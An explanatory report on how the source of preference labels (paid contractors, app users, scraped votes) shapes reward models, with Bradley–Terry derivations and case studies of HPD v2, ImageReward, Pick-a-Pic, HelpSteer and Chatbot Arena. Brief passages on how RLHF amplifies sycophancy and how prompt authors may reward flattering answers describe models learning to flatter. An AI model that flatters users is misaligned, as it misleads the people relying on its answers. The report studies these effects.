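# How the source of preference labels shapes reward data: paid raters, intrinsically motivated users and scraped community ratings

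## What does a reward model learn from preference labels?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated image, and returns a number predicting how people will rank that output against others for the same prompt. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records that a person preferred one of two outputs for the same prompt or called them a tie. The model can then score far more outputs than people could look at, and developers use the scores to select good outputs or to train the generator to produce more of them. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

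Reward models learn from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good poem or a pleasing picture, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives this as one of the core reasons the method works.

Some people who provide preference labels are paid to do so, some provide them while using an image generator or chatbot for their own purposes, and others vote in an online community without thinking about training a model. Whether this difference matters depends on how training uses the labels.

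### From two outputs to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason. The training example would look the same whether the person cared about accuracy, wanted a longer answer or liked the caveat.

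Preference labels come in several formats. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of choices between generated images, codes a preference for the first image as (1, 0), a preference for the second as (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the strength was discarded before training. A label is also purely relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

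### From labels to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it for chess players in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Give each output a score s. The chance that a person prefers X to Y is then

P(X over Y) = σ(s(X) − s(Y)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

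When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

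loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred output 2 points higher than the other one, and 2.13 if the model scores it 2 points lower. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many labels.

Now suppose that many people compare X with Y and that a fraction q of them choose X. Write d for the score gap. The average loss on this pair is

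−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)),

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = q, which means d = log(q / (1 − q)). This is the whole reason the source of the labels matters. Nothing in the calculation refers to which output is better in any sense beyond the choices themselves. The best possible reward model, by the standard of its own loss, reproduces how often the people in the data chose X. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general version: where a single set of scores can represent a population's choices, an unrestricted reward model matches them exactly, so that any systematic tilt in the reward is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

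In practice, few pairs get many labels. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, to save money. The reward model still learns roughly how often people prefer one kind of answer to another, because it uses the same weights for every pair and so pools the choices people made on similar ones. If 60% of labels favour the longer answer among pairs that otherwise look alike, the model will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher.

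With three or more outputs, giving each output a single score may make it impossible to match every pairwise frequency at once. Hamilton and colleagues show that each item's expected number of wins under the fitted model still equals the number it actually won. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the related result that the learned ranking follows the Borda count when every pair is equally likely to come up. The Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

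The Borda count can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer a different one. In an example adapted from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), raters compare three answers, U, V and W. They prefer U to V 60% of the time, U to W 60% of the time, and V to W 88% of the time. U beats both of the others, but its average win rate is 60% and V's is 64%, so the fitted scores rank V first. If the dataset leaves out the V–W comparisons, U ranks first again. The scores therefore depend on which pairs raters are shown as well as on what they prefer.

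Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. U may be by far the best answer, but its merits take effort to see, while W's faults are obvious. A choice rate near 50% can then mean either that two outputs are equally good or that the difference is hard to spot, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases alike. Xing also found cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. These cycles were larger than sampling noise would produce, and no single set of scores can represent them.

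### From scores to a generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is to choose among a generator's outputs without retraining it. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and kept the one that their reward model, PickScore, scored highest. Human judges preferred that image to one produced without this selection in 71.4% of comparisons.

The alternative is to retrain the generator. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective: choose the generator π that maximises

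average score − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the generator before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new generator's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the second term, the generator may drift towards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, so the generator learns directly from whatever the labels contain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO applies the same logistic loss to the same labels, using the change in the generator's own log-probabilities as the score.

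Retraining can also enlarge a small preference. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score / τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the old generator produced X and Y equally often, and people chose X 55% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.20. With τ = 0.1, the new generator produces X about 88% of the time.

### Prompts, responses and labels

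What exactly can a change of source alter? Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and the responses).

Someone asks something, one or more models produce two candidates, and someone chooses.

The prompt distribution depends on who writes the prompts. One Pick-a-Pic prompt is "A panda bear as a mad scientist", whereas the standard prompts for testing image generators at the time were captions of amateur photographs, such as one of a woman cutting a white cake. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from customers trying OpenAI's models. OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and the paper acknowledges that they did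 not represent all users of language models. A reward model has to extrapolate on prompts unlike those its source supplied.

Preference labels can only reveal preferences about ways in which the candidate responses differ. If both candidates are always equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality, however many there are. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between the two candidates measurable preferences, and the features that predict the annotator's choice expressed preferences. They illustrate the distinction with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that measure different preferences even though their collectors gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's candidates came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment's candidates differed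 in content, because they came from a single model prompted for four answers with "diverse values".

The label distribution is where most people would first look for an effect of the source. It depends on who the raters are, how closely they look and what they are told to do. Ouyang and colleagues say that their labelers' preferences reflected the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the people who gave them the work. Kim and colleagues, who use the same three-part breakdown, argue that more data should reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but will not remove human subjectivity and inconsistency.

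Two sources can therefore produce different reward models even if every rater in both would give the same answer to the same question, because the two groups may have been asked different questions.

### Two groups and one score

It helps to hold the first two distributions fixed and vary only who supplies the labels. Take one prompt and two outputs, X and Y. People in group A choose X 80% of the time. People in group B choose it 30% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the overall choice rate for X is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, and the reward model learns a gap of log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 in favour of X. Other mixtures give other gaps:

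| Labels from A : B | Choice rate for X | Score gap, X minus Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 0.75 | 1.10 | X |
| 50 : 50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | X |
| 40 : 60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | neither |
| 10 : 90 | 0.35 | −0.62 | Y |

The ranking flips between the first row and the last because each group's share of the labels changes, even though every rater's preferences stay the same. The tipping point is where group A supplies 40% of the labels.

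The pooled score also differs from the average of the groups' own scores. A model trained on A alone would learn a gap of 1.39, and one trained on B alone would learn −0.85. The average of those is 0.27, but the half-and-half mixture gives 0.20, because pooling averages the choice rates before converting the result into a score. *MiCRo* (2025) generalizes this by writing the overall choice probability as a weighted sum of separate Bradley–Terry models, one for each subgroup. The weights are hard to recover once the labels are pooled, because a choice rate of 0.55 on this pair would look the same if there were no groups and everyone preferred X 55% of the time.

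Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the model's training data. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the information.

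The example assumes that the model cannot tell the groups apart. If group A tends to write different prompts from group B, the model can learn one score gap for A's kind of prompt and another for B's. This gives some protection, though how much varies by dataset. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on pooled data tends to learn the majority group's preferences, and proposes a remedy that requires a record of which group each label came from.

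### Where labels come from

Most human preference labels come from three kinds of source. Paid raters label for money, whether as crowd workers doing small tasks on a platform, trained contractors or subject experts. Intrinsically motivated users label without pay while pursuing an aim or interest of their own. Scraped community ratings are votes, scores or choices that people made for a community's own purposes and someone later collected as training data.

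By 2023, image generation had a prominent example of each source of preference labels. ImageReward used rankings from hired crowd workers, who were given written criteria. Pick-a-Pic contains the logged choices of people using a free web app to make pictures. Human Preference Score (HPS) used about 25,000 ratings scraped from the Discord server of Stability AI, an image-generation company.

Paid, intrinsically motivated and scraped labels don't lie on one scale, because pay and interest are reasons for labelling, while scraping is a way of collecting labels. People may have made scraped labels for any reason. The raters on the Discord server, for example, were image-generator users, much like Pick-a-Pic's. Labels also differ in whether the rater wrote the prompt. If so, the label is first-party. A third-party label comes from someone else, who has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted.

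These distinctions can combine in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors to judge answers, mostly to customers' prompts, so the labels were paid and largely third-party. In Anthropic's early interface, paid workers held the conversation themselves and then chose between the replies, so their labels were paid and first-party. Paid annotators may also be asked for their personal preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, reports that a vendor paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, with instructions to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences".

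So a gap between a paid dataset and an unpaid one is weak evidence about the effect of pay. It may come from who wrote the prompts, the instructions, the models that produced the candidates, or the kind of person who signs up for each. First-party labelling, where people judge answers to their own prompts, isn't obviously better either. Lambert relays a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman about whether someone other than the prompt's author should do the labelling, since authors may reward answers that flatter them.

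Kirstain and colleagues argued that crowd workers lack both the intrinsic motivation to invent creative prompts and the original intent needed to judge the results. PickScore's accuracy on held-out Pick-a-Pic choices seems to support this, at 70.5% compared with 66.7% for HPS and 61.1% for ImageReward. But the test choices came from the same app as PickScore's training data, which gave it an advantage over both other models. PickScore had also trained on 583,747 examples, whereas 136,892 were collected for ImageReward.

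*Pick-a-Pic* lists differences in implementation (model size, architecture, training settings), in the scale of the data and in its distribution as possible causes of the result, and leaves separating them to future work. It does not claim that motive explained the result. "Distribution" here covers the prompts, the images and the people. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert still counts the difference between paid and volunteer raters among the field's open questions, along with whether labels made at work carry over to the people who use the model. In 2023 nobody had trained the same network on equal numbers of labels from each source, let alone on labels for the same prompts and image pairs.

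## What do paid raters supply?

A buyer of preference labels can choose the prompts, the raters, the criteria they should apply and which of their answers to keep. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) documents these decisions in unusual detail. In the spring of 2023, hired contractors made the 798,090 choices between images in its Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2).

### Hiring, testing and checking

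Wu and colleagues assembled a team of 57 contractors, 50 to label images and 7 to check the labelling. New labelers went through an orientation, studied written guidelines and took a test in which they ranked 300 groups of images. The checkers marked the tests without a fixed pass mark, since tastes differ, and a candidate who often disagreed with them could still get the job by explaining the choices well. In the end 61% of candidates got through. The checkers also went over at least 10% of the tasks, comparing the labeler's favourite image with their own top choices, and spot tests continued after hiring. Labelers earned 20 yuan an hour, a little under $3 at the time, and checkers earned 25. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Wu and colleagues write that the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay.)

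The dataset is smaller than its 798,090 choices suggest. In the training data, one labeler ranked each set of four images made from the same prompt, and each ranking counts as six comparisons. The 645,090 training comparisons therefore come from 107,515 rankings, or about 2,150 per labeler if they shared the work equally. The remaining choices come from a test set, for which ten people ranked each of 400 larger groups of images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the biases of such a small team may affect the data, but the effect can't be measured because they did not record which labeler made each choice.

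The labelers didn't write the prompts and mostly never saw the original wording. About three-quarters of the training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many of these are strings of style words, some of them contradictory. The art website ArtStation is named in 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts, and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in 15.0%. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT strip out the style words and turn each prompt into one plain sentence, partly so that annotators could understand it. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as high fantasy, as a Renaissance oil painting, in a hyperrealistic style and after two named artists. ChatGPT reduced this to "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". It also dropped Robert Redford from a prompt that mentioned both him and the Star Wars character Jacen Solo.

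The image generators also worked from the rewritten prompts, so the comparisons were still fair to them. But the labels concern pictures that nobody had asked for in those words. Some raters read the prompts in machine translation, which took them even further from the original author's wording. The guidelines warn these raters that names may be garbled and suggest searching for sample images online.

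### Whose criteria?

HPD v2's guidelines invite labelers to express their own taste, but also set rules for when image quality and fit to the prompt conflict. If one image is badly distorted or blurred, labelers should prefer the other, even if it matches the prompt less well. They should use the prompt to decide only when the images are about equally attractive. One worked example uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". The first image shows a cat with elf ears where the horns should be, and the second is blurry and malformed. Labelers should rank the first image higher, though someone who badly wanted horns might disagree.

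For ImageReward, the other large paid image dataset of 2023, the rules were tighter. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, recruited annotators through a professional labelling company and tested how often each candidate agreed with the researchers and with the other annotators. They turned away candidates with low scores. The people they hired then worked through each prompt as follows:

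1. Categorize the prompt and flag it if it is unclear or harmful.
2. Give each image a score from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt (alignment), for its realism and freedom from errors (fidelity), and overall. Tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies or violent content.
3. Drag the images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

The annotation software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores from the second step. It also forced some ties, because it had only five slots for a prompt's images and a prompt could come with up to nine. An annotator with nine images had to declare four ties.

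Xu and colleagues also decided in advance how annotators should resolve conflicts between criteria. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank alignment, though a much better match to the prompt can outweigh a slight flaw. In their guidelines, Xu and colleagues also answer annotators' questions about nudity, which they say is generally considered inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". Annotators should accept it if the prompt calls for art but treat it as a violation if the picture shows a real person.

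Rules like these make labels more consistent by replacing the rater's judgement with the buyer's. Suppose that, without guidelines, half of all raters would choose the horned but malformed cat and half the one with elf ears. A reward model would learn a score gap of zero between them. If the guidelines lead 90% of raters to choose the elf ears, the gap becomes 2.2, and the chance that two raters agree rises from 50% to 82%. The raters' tastes have not changed, but the reward model has learned a policy that the researchers wrote. The higher agreement rate shows only that raters followed that policy.

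This isn't always bad. A company may have good reasons to mark down harmful images that some users would enjoy, and written rules at least let outsiders see what the company wanted. But it means we shouldn't read paid labels as a survey of taste. The researchers' view entered ImageReward's data through the guidelines, the hiring test and the test set, for which Xu and colleagues picked 466 prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than others did.

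*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of choices between chatbot answers, offers some evidence on whether raters apply the criteria they are given. Raters had to explain each choice in writing, and a language model sorted the explanations. Factors close to the guidelines' criteria, such as correctness, came up in 90.1% of them, compared with 5.9% for style and 1.4% for sycophancy. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but a rater who must justify a choice to the buyer has a strong incentive to cite the buyer's criteria, even if something else decided the choice.

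### How often do paid raters agree?

Two labelers choose the same image 78.1% of the time on HPD v2's test set and 65.3% of the time on ImageReward's. We can't attribute the gap to better raters or clearer rules without knowing how different the compared images were in each set.

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer one image to the other, and ignore ties. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both choose the first image or both choose the second, so

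agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)².

The expected agreement rate can't fall below 50%, its value when raters are evenly split. It is 61% if the Bradley–Terry score gap between the images is 1, 79% if the gap is 2, and 91% if the gap is 3. The same raters, following the same rules with the same care, will therefore agree more often when the comparisons are easier.

HPD v2's results fit this pattern. Its test images included some real photographs and the output of nine generators of very uneven quality, and Wu and colleagues report agreement separately for each pair of sources. The last column below gives the value of p that would produce each agreement rate if all the comparisons in that row were equally hard.

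| Images compared | Agreement rate | Implied share choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| HPD v2: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a weaker generator | 93.1% | 96% |
| HPD v2: all pairs | 78.1% | 87% |
| HPD v2: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% | 78% |
| HPD v2: FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two weaker generators | 61.6% | 74% |
| ImageReward test set | 65.3% | 78% |

ImageReward's test images all came from Stable Diffusion. When HPD v2's labelers compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, they agreed 65.2% of the time, almost exactly the ImageReward figure. The 13-point difference between the two datasets may therefore have little to do with the raters. The ImageReward researchers, who presumably understood the criteria best, agreed with one another on 71.2% of comparisons.

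### From contractors to specialists

The terms that papers use for their raters don't reliably show who the raters were. Wu and colleagues list HPD v2's annotators as "Expert" in a table comparing datasets, but in the text they describe them as "average annotators rather than experts in the field", with no special training in art. Xu and colleagues also call their raters experts, based on training documents and the fact that 95.8% of them had at least a college-level education. Kirstain and colleagues refer to crowd workers when they contrast paid labelling with their own app. All of these terms refer to people who were hired and briefed to judge pictures that other people had requested.

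Language-model developers began with similar workforces. For InstructGPT, the 2022 project that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, HH-RLHF, used crowd workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as first-generation work, with limited quality control and answers from models that were weak by later standards. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in Nvidia's own series, about 200 annotators in the United States followed guidelines that defined every rating level. At least two people then reviewed each annotation.

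By 2025 models' answers had become harder to judge. A rater who can't program may be able to tell which of two explanations reads better, but not which of two programs works. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for work in other languages. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a short reason.

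Specialists bring knowledge that the buyer lacks, but they still follow the buyer's rules. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators judging code had to consider whether it contained enough comments and followed established styles. All annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, including a question about what to do when feeling depressed. A reward model trained on the dataset therefore gets no direct evidence about what people want from answers to such requests.

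Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Some of the reported agreement comes from filtering. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This removes minority opinions as well as mistakes. If five specialists give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the dataset records that the second answer is better. The label does not reflect the two specialists who preferred the first answer, one of them strongly.

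The choice of vendor may also affect how strong a preference raters report. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding questions, and their ratings cluster around "better". Annotators from Translated, which handled the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers, deliberately or not, to give stronger ratings. They also note that the multilingual prompts were older and perhaps easier, which would make the answers closer in quality. Since each vendor labelled different prompts, either explanation could be right.

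Some buyers have recently stopped using comparisons. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), explains that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for professional work. Code was an exception, because a computer can check whether a program runs. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write comparable tests for other fields by setting out detailed criteria for a good answer. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Where such criteria replace comparisons, the expert writes the buyer's guidelines instead of supplying a preference label.

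Paid raters still do the older kind of rating work. The article follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her job to AI and joined a Mercor project writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it. Her next assignment was to assess conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She had 45 minutes' notice of the introductory meeting, on a Sunday evening, and worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's account, but it shows that paid rating isn't always done by an expert calmly comparing two answers in her own field.

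Pay for the work varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compares median advertised rates, which for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI on 4 December 2026. The top rate is roughly a hundred times what HPD v2's labelers earned, so paid raters have very different reasons to take the job and to do it well.

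### Careless raters and borrowed opinions

Someone paid by the task can earn more by working less carefully. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers. The researchers still paid all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Careless work is harder for a buyer to spot in preference labels, because they have no answer key as that task did, and an odd choice may simply reflect an odd taste.

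Random clicking does limited damage. If 80% of attentive raters choose output X and one label in five is a coin flip, the choice rate for X falls to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74, and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. X still scores higher. Raters who ask a chatbot to choose for them can do more damage, because its choices have their own biases. Suppose attentive raters choose the longer of two answers 45% of the time, and a fifth of the labels come from a chatbot that chooses it 90% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher. Checking agreement between raters won't help much, since raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

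*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how often paid online workers use ChatGPT for their submissions. For the study, 408 weekly ChatGPT users shared their chat histories and their work records from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, with no detectable rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

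Earlier figures are much higher, but they measure other things. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counted people who used a chatbot for at least one written answer in a mid-2025 survey. It found under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowd-work platform, though chatbot use had to be inferred from signs such as pasted text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of chatbots that appeared to complete whole surveys. Mechanical Turk again stood out, at 16%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 out of 100 said they had seen chatbot use in their data. Those researchers may each have noticed only one case, so the rate per answer could still be very low.

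A reasonable starting estimate is that 1% of preference labels from a good platform are chatbot-assisted, but Mechanical Turk looks like a bad place to buy labels. Workers sometimes outsource even answers that take only a click. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and more than half involved attitudes, preferences or other subjective responses. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which is worrying for specialist labelling. None of these studies observed the workforce of a commercial labelling company, and Sehgal and colleagues could detect only ChatGPT, not rival chatbots.

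Buyers often forbid raters to use AI. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators use a search engine but not a language model, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Without enforcement, workers can break a ban and still be paid. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies that explicitly prohibited AI, and the researchers running those studies paid for all 60. Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended answers, so it would miss a preference that a rater took from a language model.

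*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical check that does apply to preference labels. The buyer collects a chatbot's answers to the same questions, then measures how well one rater's answers predict another's after accounting for the chatbot's. Raters who only copy the chatbot's answers score poorly because they add no information beyond those answers. The check requires several raters to answer the same questions, so it can't be used on datasets like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have a single label.

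## What do intrinsically motivated users supply?

People who label without pay want something else in return. Pick-a-Pic users wanted pictures, and OpenAssistant volunteers wanted to help build an open chatbot. Visitors to Chatbot Arena get free access to chatbots and find out which one they liked better. Their motives affect which prompts they write, whether they judge the results and how carefully.

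### One choice for each new picture

In Kirstain and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic app, the user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user judges again, until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images, and two images without the option of a tie. Users were more engaged, and raters agreed more, when they had two images and could declare a tie.

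The researchers recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and consent to the release of their choices. The researchers banned people who generated sexual or other unsuitable content, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. The app also blocked prompts containing phrases from a list and limited each user to 1,000 interactions, though the researchers raised this limit from time to time.

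Pick-a-Pic collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users. PickScore's 583,747 training examples came from an earlier, filtered version with 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Each user contributed about 133 examples on average, while each of HPD v2's labelers made thousands of comparisons. Pick-a-Pic therefore depends much less on any one person's taste.

The examples are not fully independent, because the winning image stays on the screen for the next comparison. Ten comparisons in a row involve only eleven images, whereas ten separate pairs would involve twenty. New images also become less likely to win as the run continues. If all the images for a prompt are random draws from the same generator and the user judges them consistently, without ties, the new image in the second comparison has a 1/3 chance of winning, because it must be the best of three. By the tenth comparison it must be the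 best of eleven, and its chance falls to 9%. Many labels from a long run therefore record a preference for the same image.

### The case for people with their own ideas

Kirstain and colleagues prefer intrinsically motivated users to crowd workers partly because the users' prompts often ask for things no camera could capture, such as a ninja teddy bear or a giant ice cream cone melting into a river through a city. It seems right to use requests like these to test how well a generator serves people, at least for the people who found the app.

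The prompt's author also knows what the picture is for, but the benefit to a reward model is less clear. Suppose someone planning a poster with a dark background types "female portrait photo" and picks the darker of two images. The choice is correct for that user, but the prompt doesn't mention the background, so the reason for the choice is missing from the training data. The choice can then serve only as evidence that people in general like dark portraits, or as noise.

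Kirstain and colleagues also asked friends and coworkers to predict the users' choices. These annotators scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, under a scoring rule that gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues attribute this modest result to the annotators not knowing the user's context and idea. Differences in taste may also explain some of it. HPD v2's labelers, none of whom had written the prompts, disagreed with one another about a third of the time when they compared two versions of Stable Diffusion.

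### Repeated prompts

People who generate images for themselves have no reason to spread their effort evenly across prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the unique prompts in Pick-a-Pic occur more than 50 times each and account for 34.9% of the examples. In a training set of this size, that means roughly 1,760 prompts averaging about 115 examples each, while the remaining prompts average about 11.

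To stop a few prompts from dominating the reward model, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example by the inverse of its prompt's frequency:

weight of an example = 1 / number of examples with the same prompt.

A prompt with 100 examples then has a total weight of 100 × 1/100 = 1, the same as a prompt with two examples. The heavily repeated prompts' share of the dataset's total weight falls from 34.9% to 4.7%.

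The correction gives each prompt equal weight but doesn't balance the influence of users, so a user who writes 200 prompts has 200 times the influence of a user who writes one. Adding "8k" or "award winning" to an old prompt also creates a new prompt with full weight. A careless click on a prompt that occurs once counts 100 times as much as one on a prompt that occurs 100 times.

For the validation and test sets, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and kept one example per prompt. This prevents a few heavy users from skewing the evaluation, though they can still skew what PickScore learns.

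### Explicit images and anonymous users

An open app also collects material that its makers don't want. A list of forbidden phrases catches explicit prompts, but a generator can produce explicit images from innocent ones. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, a 2024 audit, drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic. For each example, it examined the image that the user had preferred, or one of the two at random if there was a tie. The audit found pornography, sexualized images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Some of these images came from prompts with no sexual content. The auditors sent the flagged examples to Kirstain and colleagues, who took the dataset offline.

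The audit did not compare preferred images with rejected ones, so we can't tell how often users chose an explicit image over an acceptable one and how often both were explicit. The data still seems to have affected what models produce. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that, even with innocent prompts, tuning a generator with PickScore led to more explicit and more attractive images than tuning it with HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2. Part of the difference may come from HPD v2's prompts, since ChatGPT's rewriting removed much of their sexual content along with the style words.

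Researchers still use a larger second version of Pick-a-Pic despite its faults, partly because they need to compare their methods with earlier ones. *FestDPO* (2026), which presents a method for tuning fast image generators, lists this version at 851,293 pairs. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) took the prompts for its user study from HPD v2 to spare participants explicit content, but still trained on Pick-a-Pic so that the comparison with earlier methods would be fair.

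Nobody knows much about the users either. Wu and colleagues object that the anonymity of online users makes it hard to control quality or look for bias, whereas they recorded their own contractors' age, sex and education. Kirstain and colleagues report no such details about their users. They acknowledge that some may have judged carelessly but don't estimate how many. The app may encourage this, because users can't see another image for the same prompt until they have judged the two on the screen, so someone who only wants more pictures has a reason to click on anything. The researchers' speed check would catch the fastest of these users, but not those who click carelessly at a normal pace.

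### A blind vote between two chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the largest current source of preference labels from people using a tool for their own purposes. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities started it in the spring of 2023, and it has since become a company. It had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January, according to the investment-research firm Sacra.

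In Arena's main mode, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models chosen by the platform. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Otherwise, people may reward a brand they like. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can also compare models they pick by name, but those votes don't count towards the public leaderboard.

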